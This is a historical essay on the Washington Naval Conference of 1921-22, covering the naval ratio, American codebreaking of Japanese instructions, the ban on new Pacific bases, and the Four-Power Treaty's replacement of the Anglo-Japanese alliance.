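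The British government could therefore stay level without paying for a race it was likely to lose. This suited Britain, which was also dealing with revolts in Ireland and India and fighting in Egypt and Afghanistan. Erik Goldstein, in Goldstein and Maurer, quotes the foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, saying that its object was "to keep what we have obtained".

Japan's gain is the least obvious because the ratio looks like a defeat for it. Katō Tomosaburō told his colleagues that Japan was far weaker than the two English-speaking powers, so it was to Japan's advantage "to keep them tied down" to 10:10:6. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes his reasoning that the limit would also make the Americans shrink the fleet that threatened Japanese interests in the Pacific.

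How much this was worth depends on what would have happened otherwise. If both countries had completed the ships on Hughes's lists, Japan would have had about 53 per cent of the American tonnage, excluding the old ships. Japan planned eight more ships, and with all of them it would have passed 70 per cent of the American programme as it then stood. But the United States had no reason to keep its programme at that size, and Katō no longer believed Japan could complete its own. According to Costlow, when Katō learned of the American invitation he said that there was "no chance of building an eight-eight fleet" and that he wanted to scrap the plan when he got the opportunity.

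The two countries' budgets support Katō. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), an American naval commentary, puts Japan's naval spending at nearly half of its national revenue and America's at less than a tenth. The Japanese figure is probably too high for the navy alone, but the naval race was clearly straining Japan's finances and not America's. If Congress would have stopped paying for the American ships anyway, Japan gained nothing by accepting 60 per cent, but Katō could hardly have counted on that in 1921.

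### The two Katōs

Katō Tomosaburō and Katō Kanji agreed that American industry was far stronger than Japan's, but they drew opposite conclusions from this.

Tomosaburō concluded from the First World War that modern war used up a nation's whole strength. A large fleet was of little use without factories and trade to support it, so he thought Japan should have "a peacetime armament commensurate with its national strength" and avoid war with America. He defined the essence of national defence as avoiding such a war through diplomacy.

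Kanji thought that American wealth was a reason for Japan to have more ships in peacetime. The United States could quickly turn its industry to war production once fighting began, so it could start with a smaller fleet. Japan could not catch up later and would have to win a decisive battle early. Kanji also objected on grounds of honour, because he believed that a sovereign nation was entitled to equality and that accepting 70 per cent was already the most Japan should concede.

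Kanji's position was standard in the navy. In late July 1921 its committee on arms limitation had resolved that Japan "absolutely requires" at least 70 per cent of the American strength. Tomosaburō ignored the resolution because he wanted to be free to negotiate. The prime minister, Hara Kei, had made him chief delegate because he believed that only Tomosaburō, and no civilian, could restrain the navy. Tomosaburō, the navy minister, was himself an admiral on active duty, so the government was relying on a naval officer to exercise civilian control over the navy.

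Hughes's speech left Tomosaburō "dumbfounded", Asada writes, but he decided at once that Japan had to accept the plan. Kanji kept fighting it. Without telling Tomosaburō, he had the delegation's telegraph officer send his objections, drafted by his confidant Captain Suetsugu Nobumasa, directly to the Naval General Staff in Tokyo. Tomosaburō had anticipated this and had already used a private channel to his vice-minister to obtain the approval of the government and of Admiral Tōgō Heihachirō, who had destroyed the Russian fleet at Tsushima in 1905 and whose word few officers would challenge.

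The navy's leaders in Tokyo kept their doctrine even as they gave way. In their reply, which Costlow quotes, they called 70 per cent "absolutely mandatory" and a successful conference "absolutely imperative". They expected an even fiercer race if the talks failed, and Japan could not match American numbers, so they accepted less than 70 per cent as unavoidable. They still thought 60 per cent was too low, but they had concluded that Japan would be in more danger without a treaty than with a bad one.

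Kanji did not accept the ratio. On the day Japan agreed to it, someone saw him in tears, shouting that "war with America starts now". He later led the treaty's opponents inside the navy.

Historians disagree about what Tomosaburō wanted. Costlow reads the remark about tying the other powers down as evidence that Japan wanted a military advantage and had little interest in better relations. Asada thinks that better relations with America were his first aim. The remark is weak evidence for Costlow's view, because Tomosaburō was addressing colleagues who cared about military advantage and would have chosen his arguments to suit them. What he told Hughes about good feeling between the two peoples calls for equal caution. His decisions are a better guide to his aims. He overrode his own service to get an agreement, at some personal sacrifice, when he was already ill with colon cancer.

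Katō did reassure the American admiral William Pratt, who had watched him closely during the conference to find out what kind of man he was. After Katō died in August 1923, Pratt wrote to a Japanese friend that he had felt any misunderstanding between the two countries could be settled while Katō was in charge. Pratt was reassured about motives, but his reassurance depended on confidence in one man and lasted only eighteen months after the signing.

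### Reading Tokyo's instructions

The American delegation had another way to find out what Japan wanted. Herbert Yardley, a former State Department code clerk, ran a secret office in New York called the Cipher Bureau, disguised as a company that compiled commercial codes. The State and War Departments had agreed in May 1919 to fund it so that the government could keep reading foreign messages in peacetime. Telegraph companies gave the bureau copies of the cables.

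In July 1919 Yardley promised to solve Japan's diplomatic code within a year or resign, though neither he nor anyone on his staff spoke Japanese. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a biographical essay from the National Security Agency (NSA), today's American codebreaking service, reports that within five months he had identified enough of the code to know he had the solution. The bureau then hired a former missionary as a translator and produced its first Japanese message in February 1920. During the conference Yardley and a staff of fourteen often worked nights and weekends. The U.S. Army puts their output at nearly 5,000 messages.

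Yardley thought the most important telegram his bureau ever handled was number 700, which Tokyo sent to Katō Tomosaburō on 28 November 1921. His staff had it in English by 2 December. The Japanese government wanted to "avoid any clash with Great Britain and America, especially America" over the limits. Katō should go on asking for 70 per cent, but could accept 60 if pressed. Yardley later compared the advantage this gave the Americans to seeing an opponent's face-down card in stud poker.

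The telegram probably mattered less than *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* suggests when it concludes that Hughes now had only to keep pressing. In November, before Tokyo sent the message, Hughes had already told his ambassador that the United States regarded 60 per cent as essential. He also heard much the same thing from Katō himself, who met him and Balfour on 2 December, the day the bureau read the telegram. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a record of an American policy meeting in the 1930s, includes extracts from the minutes. Katō said he believed Japan was entitled to 70 per cent but did not want to argue the technical case. He then more or less signalled that he was ready to accept 60 by asking, supposing Japan conceded it, "by what arguments could he justify it to his own people?"

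Ordinary diplomacy provided similar evidence a few days later, when *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* reported that the foreign minister, Uchida, was prepared to yield on the ratio as part of a wider Pacific settlement. Uchida had told the Privy Council, the emperor's senior advisers, that Britain, France and the United States would stand together and that Japan must not be isolated. The council's members understood that the government would not insist on 70 per cent.

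NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) describes the decrypts as "of mixed importance". Some arrived in time and revealed the arguments within the Japanese government. Others arrived late and repeated what was already in the newspapers, although even these helped the Americans judge which press reports to believe. The book still credits the decrypts with helping the negotiators bring Japan down to its minimum. Nedved's *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley* (2023) also credits the bureau with finding out how far Japan would go in a separate dispute over undersea cables at the Pacific island of Yap. Hughes would probably have asked for 60 per cent anyway, but the telegram seems to have made him more confident that he could hold out for it without wrecking the conference.

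### Bargaining when one side knows the other's minimum

The intercepted telegram was unusually good evidence of Japan's intentions. Katō might have said things in Washington for effect, but his government had no reason to posture in a secret message to its own delegate. Hughes could tell from it that Japan did not secretly want a confrontation in November 1921, but not whether the government was friendly or merely short of money, or what a later cabinet would want.

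Japan had no similar insight into the American position. The Americans might have settled for 65 per cent if Katō had held firm, but he had no way to find out. This put Japan at a disadvantage in bargaining, and it also meant that the Americans got most of the reassurance. Hughes could compare Katō's words with his instructions from Tokyo, while Katō had to judge Hughes by his public offer and the ships he was willing to scrap.

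Knowing the other side's minimum also tempts a negotiator to push them all the way down to it. That is sensible if the aim is to win the negotiation, but riskier if the aim is an agreement both countries will want to keep, because a government that has conceded all it could bear to has little left to offer its critics. Katō warned Hughes on 2 December that the concession would "rankle in the minds of the Japanese people" unless he could satisfy them. Yardley made matters worse in 1931 by publishing a memoir, *The American Black Chamber*, that sold well at home and abroad. Japanese who already thought the ratio unfair could now read that the Americans had seen their delegate's instructions.

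The importance of the codebreaking is easy to overstate. Katō Kanji was furious about the ratio long before anyone in Japan could have read Yardley's book, and he would have been just as furious if Hughes had got 60 per cent by guesswork. The limit on the American fleet was also worth the same to Japan however Hughes had arrived at it.

Hughes got the minimum ratio, but he let Japan keep the *Mutsu* and agreed to discuss another request, which Katō had made on 2 December, for a halt to new work on American fortifications in the Pacific islands. Katō had noticed that news of these fortifications always caused alarm in Japan. His own navy reckoned that 60 per cent was too little to stop an American fleet that could reach Japanese waters at full strength. He considered the bases at Guam and in the Philippines more important than the last few points of the ratio, because without them the American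 fleet would have great difficulty getting there.

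## The ban on new bases and fortifications in the Pacific

Katō got most of what he wanted in Article XIX of the Five-Power Treaty, which stopped the United States, Britain and Japan from building new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. In his chapter in Goldstein and Maurer on American war planning through the 1920s, William Braisted describes this as the part of the treaty that stunned American naval officers. Bases affected how many of the battleships each navy was allowed under the ratio could reach an enemy and fight when they got there.

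### What the article froze

The three governments agreed to maintain the "status quo" in fortifications and naval bases as of the day they signed. This article did not bind France or Italy. The territories below come from the text of the *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922) in Foreign Relations of the United States.

| | Frozen | Exempt |
|---|---|---|
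| United States | The Philippines, Guam, the Aleutians and all other Pacific islands, including any acquired later | Hawaii; islands next to the coasts of the United States, Alaska (except the Aleutians) and the Panama Canal Zone |
| Britain | Hong Kong and all Pacific islands east of 110° east, including any acquired later | Islands next to the coast of Canada; Australia and its territories; New Zealand; everything west of the line |
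| Japan | The Kuriles, the Bonins, Amami-Oshima, the Loochoos (Ryukyus), Formosa (Taiwan), the Pescadores and any islands acquired later | The main home islands |

The treaty banned new bases and fortifications on all American and British islands in the Pacific, with some exceptions, but for Japan it named the specific islands covered. The main Japanese islands were not on that list, so Japan could enlarge its home dockyards, just as the United States could at Pearl Harbor.

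The article's restrictions on Britain applied only east of the meridian of 110° east, which runs between Singapore, at about 104°, and Hong Kong, at about 114°. Britain could therefore develop a large base at Singapore, which the article does not mention, but had to leave Hong Kong as it was.

In the frozen territories, keeping the status quo meant:

- no new fortifications or naval bases;
- no increase in the existing facilities for repairing and maintaining warships;
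- no increase in coast defences.

Governments could still repair and replace worn-out weapons and equipment, as they normally would in peacetime. No government had to demolish existing fortifications, so the Americans kept their heavy guns on Corregidor and the other islands at the mouth of Manila Bay. The article also did not limit ships, aircraft or troops. The Joint Army and Navy Board, which coordinated American war planning, reached that conclusion in May 1922, although it thought it unwise to send more of these forces to the Philippines just then.

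### How Japan obtained the ban

Katō first raised the idea with Balfour on 1 December 1921. The conference minutes quoted by Pell show that he wanted the Americans to stop adding to their forts and bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. In return he offered not to fortify Formosa, the Pescadores and Oshima. He warned that even with such a deal he would have considerable difficulty accepting the 60 per cent ratio.

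Hughes doubted that the American public would accept any limit on its right to fortify American territory. He suggested that a base, from which a fleet could attack, was different from a fort that only defended an island. He also tentatively proposed a plan, which he had not yet shown to Harding, that would let either country fortify its islands if it gave notice. The other could then end the whole naval agreement and start building ships. This would have been worth much less to Japan than a ban, because if the Americans had fortified Guam, Japan could have responded only by building battleships, which took years and which it could not afford.

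The distinction between bases and forts would also have been hard to apply. In Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties*, an American naval critic argued that Guam needed only naval stores and enough defences to keep off a battle fleet. The American fleet could then refuel there and cut Japan's communications with any force it had sent to the Philippines. The defences that protected Guam would thus also have helped the American fleet operate less than 1,400 miles from Japan's main naval bases. The final article froze both bases and coast defences.

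On 2 December Hughes told Katō that he would consider a ban only if Japan accepted the American proposal on ships and the Four-Power Treaty on Pacific islands, and if the ban bound everyone who signed that treaty. The final article dropped the last condition and left out France. The ban gave Katō what 1914-1918-online describes as compensation for the lower ratio, but the powers still had to agree on which islands it would cover.

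That took until late January, and the hardest argument was about islands near Australia. Michael Graham Fry, in Goldstein and Maurer, reconstructs the argument from the British Empire delegation's records. On 2 December George Pearce, the Australian delegate, insisted that the ban must not touch Singapore. Balfour said the subject had not come up with Hughes or Katō and that he "preferred to leave it alone".

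Pearce assumed the ban would also spare the islands Australia governed. In January he saw a draft that seemed to rule out bases in places such as New Guinea. He objected that Sydney was useless as a base for a war against Japan and that Jellicoe, in his report on the empire's naval needs, had called for bases in the islands to the north. Pearce wanted the ban to stop at the equator, while Japan wanted it to cover everything except Australia and New Zealand themselves.

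Balfour took up Pearce's case, somewhat reluctantly by Pearce's account, and argued that if the islands off Canada and California were exempt, those under Australia and New Zealand should be too. Katō would not agree and referred the question to Tokyo. The Americans wavered because they feared the dispute would wreck the treaty. By 25 January the negotiators had settled on wording that exempted Australia "and its Territories". Five days later the Press Association's *Arms Conference*, a cable from Washington, reported that Japan had given the plan general approval.

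### Why a fleet needed bases

The voyage from San Francisco to Manila covered nearly 7,000 miles: 2,100 to Hawaii, 3,300 more to Guam and another 1,500 to the Philippines. According to the American critic, a fleet at Hawaii could steam almost 4,000 miles if it was sure of refueling at its destination. Without a base there, it could operate only about 2,000 miles out, well short of Guam, however many battleships it had.

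The fleet could bring its own fuel, but only with a great many ships to carry it. In September 1922 American planners estimated that an expedition to the Philippines would require 35 per cent of the country's merchant ships and all its tankers. The navy's change from coal to oil eased the problem but did not solve it.

The American fleet would also have had difficulty with repairs. A battleship damaged below the waterline usually has to go into a dry dock, where workers can reach the hull. The Americans had no dock in the western Pacific for their largest ships, so a battleship torpedoed off Manila would have faced a voyage of nearly 5,000 miles to Hawaii. A defending Japanese fleet would have been much closer to its own yards and could have returned repaired ships to the fight.

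The Americans also expected to lose ships on the way. Japanese raiders could attack the slow supply vessels, and the battleships would have to stay close to protect them. Braisted describes the formation the navy devised for the crossing, with the battleships in a ring around the supply ships and outer rings of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. In one exercise the fleet was to defend its supply ships against a raiding force, but the two sides failed to find each other.

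Article XIX froze only facilities on shore, so the navy planned to get around these problems by bringing its own. A secret appendix to its war plans, adopted in 1923, described floating dry docks and enough other equipment for two bases. A dock for the largest ships would take eighteen months to build, and Theodore Roosevelt Jr. called it the "all important essential" for an advance across the Pacific. But the General Board, which advised the secretary of the navy, would not give a dock priority over ships, and money was short for both.

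Some officers thought the fleet could manage without new bases. In 1925 Admiral Robert Coontz took 56 vessels, including twelve battleships, from Hawaii to Australia and New Zealand, about as far as from Pearl Harbor to Manila. He considered this proof that the fleet could maintain itself far from home. The voyage is weak evidence about a war, since the fleet was visiting friendly ports and nobody attacked it.

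### How distance changed the ratio

A small calculation illustrates how the ratio and the ban worked together. Its numbers are not estimates of what either fleet could do.

Let *f* be the share of a fleet's fighting strength that remains after it crosses the ocean. If *f* is 0.5, the fleet has lost half its strength to losses at sea, breakdowns, fuel shortages and ships that had to turn back. The defending fleet fights near its own bases at full strength.

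An American fleet attacking Japan brings 5*f* against Japan's 3, so it is stronger only if *f* is greater than 0.6. A Japanese fleet attacking the United States brings 3*f* against 5. To be stronger, it would need *f* to be greater than 1.67, but *f* cannot exceed 1.

| Share that can fight (*f*) | Near Japan: United States against Japan | Near the United States: Japan against United States |
|---|---|---|
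| 1.0 | 5.0 against 3 | 3.0 against 5 |
| 0.67 | 3.3 against 3 | 2.0 against 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 against 3 | 1.5 against 5 |

When *f* is below 0.6, each country has the stronger fleet in its own waters and neither can successfully attack the other. But if ships lost no strength crossing the Pacific, the 5:3 ratio would make the United States stronger everywhere, and only the Americans would be safe. Japan's safety therefore depended on a low *f*, which a well-equipped American base at Guam or Manila would have raised.

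The calculation also shows why Katō could accept fewer ships in return for a ban on new bases. The Japanese navy's rule that an attacker needed a 50 per cent margin amounts to assuming that *f* is two-thirds. With that value, Japan's 3 falls just short of the American 3.3, while a 70 per cent fleet, 3.5, is just enough. But if the lack of bases pushed *f* below 0.6, Japan would be safe with the smaller fleet. On this reasoning, a fairly modest handicap to the American fleet was worth as much to Japan as the extra battleships Katō Kanji wanted.

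The calculation is simpler than a real war would have been. It assumes that the stronger battle fleet wins, leaves out aircraft and submarines, and assumes that the Americans bring every battleship they have. In the mid-1920s they kept their twelve strongest in the Pacific and six older ones in the Atlantic. If every ship counts equally, the Pacific battleships alone make up two-thirds of the American 5, or 3.3, and would be stronger than Japan's fleet only if *f* were above 0.9.

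The ban benefited Japan more than the United States. The ratio alone protected Hawaii and the American west coast from a Japanese battle fleet, so the ban added little to American security at home. It did stop Japan from fortifying Formosa, which lies close to the Philippines. But according to Pell, an American official who searched the minutes in 1936 concluded that the United States had agreed to the ban largely as a concession to Japan.

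Like the scrapping of battleships, the ban protected Japan even if the United States turned hostile. An American fleet would have had nowhere to refuel and repair near Japan until the United States had broken the treaty and built a base, or captured one.

### The price in the Philippines, Guam and China

The United States also had territory on Japan's side of the Pacific. The American critic expected Japan to capture Guam and most of the Philippines within about two weeks of the start of a war. He thought the United States would then need about three years to fight its way back from Hawaii to a base in the region. He called the result "virtually complete disarmament by the United States in the Far East" and believed the argument over the ratio was meant to hide Japan's real objective.

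Katō Tomosaburō cared more about the bases than the ratio, but the dispute over the ratio was real, as Katō Kanji's tears show. Even before the conference, in 1919 and 1920, American planners expected Guam and the Philippines to fall long before the fleet arrived. The American navy had wanted a main base in one or the other for years but never obtained enough money, and in 1922 it lost the chance to build one.

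The planners spent the rest of the decade trying to recover from this. In 1923 they made holding Manila Bay a priority and accepted the risk of sending the fleet there quickly, without docks or secure supplies. By 1924 Roosevelt thought the loss of the Philippines early in a war "more than probable". In 1928 army officers in the islands estimated that the forts at the mouth of Manila Bay could hold out for no more than 90 days. The officers proposed to defend only the entrances, which might keep the Japanese fleet out of the bay but would not preserve the bay as a base for the American fleet.

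The historian Arthur Tiedemann, quoted by Krepon in Arms Control Wonk, judged that the treaty secured the home territories of both countries but gave Japan "an unchallengeable control in East Asian waters". The usual reply is that Congress would not have paid for the bases anyway. Thomas Buckley, in Goldstein and Maurer, thinks neither Congress nor the public would have supported a programme of battleships and Pacific fortifications, and Maurer adds that the British government did not want to pay for strong forward bases either. Krepon also quotes Henry Stimson, who negotiated the next naval treaty in 1930 and later blamed Congress, the president and the public for the lack of new warships, an argument that also applies to bases.

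The record supports this reply. When American officials discussed the article in 1936, Admiral William Standley pointed out that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them and called it absurd to start then. General Stanley Embick said the army considered the islands indefensible. Yet Congress could have changed its mind in any year, and Article XIX removed that option while the treaty lasted. This gave Japan assurance, but it also meant the Americans gave up an option they would need most if Japan became more dangerous.

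China had more to fear from that possibility than the United States did, because an American fleet that could not safely reach Japan could not easily reach the Chinese coast either. The critic described the region as an experiment in relying on agreements alone, since Japan was the only power with strong forces there. China was not a party to Article XIX and received promises in the Nine-Power Treaty instead. The ban applied whatever Japan's aims were. It removed a reason for Japan to arm if Japan wanted only to be safe, but it made expansion in China less risky if Japan wanted that.

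### Japan's mandated islands

Japan's list omitted some of the most important islands in the Pacific. Japan had taken the Marshalls, the Carolines and the Marianas (except Guam, which was American) from Germany during the First World War, and now governed them under a League of Nations mandate. The mandate prohibited Japan from building fortifications or military bases on the islands, so it had much the same effect as Article XIX.

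These islands lay along the route from Hawaii to the Philippines. If Japan fortified them, its aircraft and submarines could attack an American fleet for much of the way. Braisted notes that American planners saw the unfortified islands as possible stopping places for their fleet, and their early plans for a war with Japan included capturing the Marshalls and the Carolines. Before the conference, the General Board warned against any agreement that would neutralise the islands or let Japan fortify them, because either might deny them to the United States.

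Japan thus had a military reason to break the League's rule, and the Americans knew it. The League received annual reports from Japan but had no inspectors on the islands. Japan admitted few foreign ships, and American officers came to suspect that it was secretly building bases there. Keeping visitors out did little to ease that suspicion, but letting them in would have helped the Americans survey the harbours they planned to seize.

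## The Four-Power Treaty and the end of the Anglo-Japanese alliance

Hughes and Katō negotiated the ratio and the base freeze as if each navy would fight alone. But Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, and their combined fleets would be stronger than the American fleet, so American leaders wanted the alliance to end before they limited their own fleet.

### The alliance and American fears of it

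Britain and Japan first formed their alliance to guard against Russia. Each promised to stay neutral if the other went to war with one power over its interests in East Asia, and to join the fighting if a second power sided with the enemy. In 1905 they agreed to help each other against an attack by even one power, and in 1911 they renewed the treaty for ten years. During the First World War, Japanese warships escorted Australian and New Zealand troops to Europe.

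By 1921 Germany had lost its fleet and Russia was in ruins, so the alliance no longer had an obvious enemy. Erik Goldstein, in Goldstein and Maurer, writes that the two partners had little sense of common purpose. That October the British naval staff recommended that Britain keep a 3 to 2 margin over its ally Japan.

An Anglo-Japanese war against the United States was very unlikely. The 1911 alliance treaty released each ally from any duty to fight a country with which it had a general arbitration treaty, a clause meant to exclude the United States. But the US Senate had refused to accept such a treaty with Britain without changes, so the exclusion depended on how the clause was interpreted. American officials also objected that the alliance gave Japan a powerful friend in disputes over China. Hughes told the British informally that he viewed renewal of the alliance in any form "with disquietude".

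Curzon warned Winston Churchill in September 1921 that the Americans could always demand interest on the war debt if Britain would not stop building ships and end its "objectionable association with Japan".

### Why the ratio depended on the alliance

If the Anglo-Japanese alliance had continued, the United States would have faced two allies with a combined limit of 840,000 tons of battleships under the Five-Power Treaty, against its own limit of 525,000.

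| Possible opponents | Tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States against Britain and Japan together | 525,000 against 840,000 | 5 to 8 |
| United States against Britain | 525,000 against 525,000 | 5 to 5 |
| United States against Japan | 525,000 against 315,000 | 5 to 3 |
| Japan against the United States and Britain together | 315,000 against 1,050,000 | 3 to 10 |

Adjusting the ratio could not fix this. If the British and American fleets were equal, Britain and Japan together would always exceed the United States by the size of Japan's fleet. To match them both, the United States would have needed 840,000 tons, or 1.6 times Britain's tonnage, and Britain had come to Washington to avoid such an American lead.

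If the alliance had continued, the American fleet would have been too weak even to defend itself against Britain and Japan together. By the Japanese navy's rule, an attacker needs one and a half times the defender's strength, and the allies would have had 1.6 times. Reducing that to 1.5 would have meant limiting Japan to half the American tonnage, when its admirals already thought 60 per cent was too low. The United States would also have had to divide its fleet between two oceans or leave one coast exposed. Without the alliance, it could compare its fleet with each navy separately, and it found both ratios acceptable.

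### Canada against Australia

British leaders and the prime ministers of the self-governing dominions debated the alliance at the Imperial Conference in London in the summer of 1921. Billy Hughes, the Australian prime minister, called for its renewal in his opening speech, which is printed in the published record, *Conference of Prime Ministers and Representatives of the United Kingdom, the Dominions* (1921). He argued that dropping the alliance would isolate Japan and wound its pride, and that Britain would have more influence over Japanese policy as an ally than as a potential enemy. But he insisted that any new treaty plainly exclude war with the United States. New Zealand's prime minister, William Massey, supported him, according to a press cable headed *Imperial Conference*.

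Australia wanted the alliance because it feared Japan. Michael Graham Fry, in Goldstein and Maurer, quotes the view of Australian officials that the Japanese were "too many, too clever and too yellow". The same officials wanted a treaty to restrain Japan. Australia and New Zealand were far from Britain's main fleet and could not count on American protection.

Canada's prime minister, Arthur Meighen, wanted the Anglo-Japanese alliance to end because he cared most about good relations between Britain and the United States. He argued that the alliance gave Americans both a reason and an excuse to build warships, and that ending it would lead to a naval agreement. Some hoped to get American concessions on ships in exchange for ending the alliance, but Meighen thought this would not work.

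Events supported Meighen on the link between the alliance and the ships, but Australia's case for keeping the alliance was also strong. Balfour warned the conference against turning "a faithful friend into a very formidable enemy" when Britain was unprepared to fight one. Curzon thought the alliance had given Britain a "controlling influence" over Japan's ambitions. But that influence had limits. Japan had seized the German-held part of Shandong in 1914, while allied with Britain, and was still there seven years later.

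The prime ministers agreed that the best outcome would be an arrangement between Britain, Japan and the United States that was not an alliance. Lloyd George confirmed on 27 July that if they could not get one, a modified alliance would stay in force until either partner gave a year's notice. The government's lawyers had ruled that neither partner had yet done so. The British also wanted to settle Pacific questions with the Americans and Japanese before the disarmament talks began, because they expected this to make the talks easier. The American government refused to hold a preliminary meeting.

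### From three powers to four

Balfour therefore brought his proposals to Washington and, the day before the conference opened, gave Hughes a draft agreement for the three powers. A Foreign Office memorandum had already conceded that, without the alliance's military clauses, such a pact would be "merely a declaration of policy". Goldstein remarks that Hughes had no reason to offer anything in return, since Britain was volunteering to give way.

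Hughes wanted France to join. Without it, the pact would have linked the United States only with Britain and Japan, and senators could have mistaken it for an enlarged version of their alliance. That suspicion had some basis, because the American naval critic published by Teaching American History believed Britain had come to the conference hoping for a three-way alliance. France also held Pacific islands, which gave it a natural claim to join, and membership offered its government some consolation for a low battleship allowance.

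The four governments signed the treaty on 13 December 1921. It has only four articles:

- **Article I.** The parties agree to respect one another's rights over their islands in the Pacific. If a dispute about a Pacific question involves those rights and diplomacy fails to settle it, the governments concerned must invite the others to a joint conference.
- **Article II.** If another power threatens those rights by "aggressive action", the parties must "communicate with one another fully and frankly" about what to do, "jointly or separately".
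- **Article III.** The treaty lasts for ten years and then continues until a party withdraws on a year's notice.
- **Article IV.** The treaty takes effect when all four governments have deposited their ratifications in Washington, and the Anglo-Japanese alliance ends at that moment.

The Anglo-Japanese alliance lasted until the Four-Power Treaty came into force, which UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Japan, and the United States* (1921) dates to 17 August 1923. Japan therefore never had to give up its ally before the replacement was in place. The encyclopedia entry *Four-Power Treaty* incorrectly states that Britain let the alliance expire in 1921.

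An accompanying declaration excluded matters within a country's domestic jurisdiction. Salmond (1922) explained in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* that no government would have to discuss what it did on its own territory unless its actions infringed another country's rights. This protected the United States' and the dominions' immigration laws, which Japan resented.

The treaty at first covered Japan's home islands, along with Australia and New Zealand. The Japanese government asked to exclude the home islands so that the treaty would apply only to Japan's outlying possessions, as with the other powers. The supplementary agreement in the Office of the Historian's *Treaty Series No. 670* (1922) therefore limits the Japanese territories covered to southern Sakhalin, Formosa, the Pescadores and the islands Japan held under its League mandate.

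### What Japan lost

The alliance had obliged Britain to give Japan military help, whereas the Four-Power Treaty obliged it only to consult with Japan, the United States and France. Masanao Hanihara, one of the Japanese delegates, denied that his colleagues regarded the new treaty as a substitute for the old one, and pointed out in a cable collected by Papers Past how little the two texts had in common.

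Japan also lost some diplomatic standing. *Japan Resents the Washington Setback*, a Japanese commentary from 1922, complained that Japan would now have to submit its claims to a "court of four Powers", where Britain was too weak to oppose the United States. This exaggerated the treaty's legal effect, since the treaty had no voting procedure and gave nobody the power to impose a decision. But the fear of isolation was reasonable, because the naval ratio still allowed Britain and the United States to combine against Japan with a 10 to 3 advantage, even though the end of the alliance had removed the danger of Britain and Japan combining against the United States with an advantage of 8 to 5.

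In return, Japan's three most likely rivals promised to respect its island possessions, and the base freeze made it harder for them to attack. The Harvard Crimson's *Maltreating the Treaty*, an editorial of March 1922, counted Japan as a clear gainer in security and prestige, but overlooked how much more Britain had promised Japan under the alliance.

### The fight in the Senate

Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, an American delegate, presented the treaty to the conference on 10 December. The Spectator reported that he described it as an attempt to prevent war by relying on the signatories' "good faith and honest intentions". Lodge had led the opposition to the League of Nations two years earlier, partly because he thought it might commit the United States to foreign wars. His opponents made much the same objection to this treaty. They argued that if four governments agreed to discuss "the most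 efficient measures" against an aggressor, the United States might be morally bound to join in whatever the others decided.

The White House had already declared "once and for all" that the treaty required no such thing, but senators wanted a formal reservation. Thomas Walsh proposed that any country with an interest in a dispute should attend the joint conferences, whether or not it had signed the treaty. The Senate instead adopted Frank Brandegee's reservation, which recorded the American understanding that the treaty contained no commitment to armed force, no alliance and no obligation to join in anyone's defence.

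The Harvard Crimson had argued in February that a meaningless reservation would be "a childish gesture unworthy of the Senate", and that a meaningful one would be objectionable. Brandegee's reservation added very little legally, since the treaty already lacked any duty to fight, but it mattered politically because Britain, France and Japan knew in advance that they could not expect American forces.

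The Senate approved the treaty in March 1922 by 67 votes to 27. *The Four-Power Pact*, a press report, gives 55 Republicans and two Democrats in favour, but the second figure must be a misprint for twelve. The treaty needed a two-thirds majority, or 63 of the 94 votes, so it would have failed without Democratic support. William Borah, whose resolution had helped bring about the conference, was one of the four Republicans who voted against it.

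### What a promise to consult is worth

A government gives up almost nothing by promising to consult. Even a government that planned to seize an island could sign the treaty, attend the joint conference and keep preparing, so its signature was poor evidence of peaceful motives. The promise also applied only to rights over islands, so a dispute over Chinese territory would fall outside it unless the dispute also threatened those rights.

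Consultation would do nothing against a surprise attack, but it could still help in a dispute that nobody wanted to turn into a war. It gave governments a reason to meet before they acted, and a refusal to attend would warn the others.

Most of the reassurance for the United States came from Article IV, which ended the Anglo-Japanese alliance once the treaty was ratified. Lodge thought this was the treaty's most important feature. Britain no longer had a duty to fight for Japan, and no one had to trust either government to keep a promise in a crisis. Ending the alliance resembled scrapping battleships because it removed military strength on which Japan might have relied, but it was much easier to reverse. Britain and Japan could have negotiated a new alliance in a few months, while a new battleship took years to build.

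The Americans had probably overestimated the danger from the alliance. But Congress could cite it as a reason to build ships whether or not Britain would ever have honoured it against the United States, and ending the alliance removed that argument.

### China and Shandong

The great powers' worst disputes in the region were about China, where a weak central government had left room for foreigners to compete for territory, railways and trade. In the Nine-Power Treaty, the governments with interests there promised to respect China's independence and territory. They also agreed to give all countries equal commercial opportunity, a principle known as the open door, and not to support new spheres of influence. They promised to communicate fully and frankly if a question arose about the treaty.

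Balfour had proposed a stronger agreement. The draft he handed to Hughes on 11 November, published by the Office of the Historian (1921), would have given the powers' diplomats in Peking "the executive authority of carrying out this Agreement" and arranged regular meetings between the parties. The treaty contains neither provision, though a separate resolution set up a board to consider questions that arose under it. The treaty took effect on 5 August 1925, three and a half years after the signing.

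The Shandong settlement was more concrete. Germany had obtained a 99-year lease on part of the province in 1898. The Treaty of Versailles transferred these rights to Japan, so China refused to sign it. Japan and China now negotiated directly, with British and American representatives present. Salmond reported that Japan agreed to return the leased territory, withdraw its troops and give up the railway in exchange for payment. China could see whether the soldiers had left, and Japan had handed the territory back by the end of 1922.

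### Goldman's two kinds of arms control

The political scientist Emily Goldman (1994), in *Sunken Treaties*, distinguishes two strategies of arms control. Governments can combine limits on weapons with an attempt to settle their political conflicts, or they can agree only on technical limits. She thinks Cold War theorists came to expect too little of arms control because they focused so heavily on the superpowers and nuclear weapons. In her view, the interwar naval treaties show that arms control can also change the relations between powers.

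The end of the alliance is good evidence for her distinction. No ratio would have satisfied everyone while the alliance lasted, so negotiators who treated the problem as purely technical and took the alliance as given would have failed. The governments at Washington changed who was likely to fight on whose side, and the 525,000 tons that had looked inadequate to the Americans became enough. The dominion prime ministers had expected something like this when they asked for talks on the Pacific before the talks on ships.

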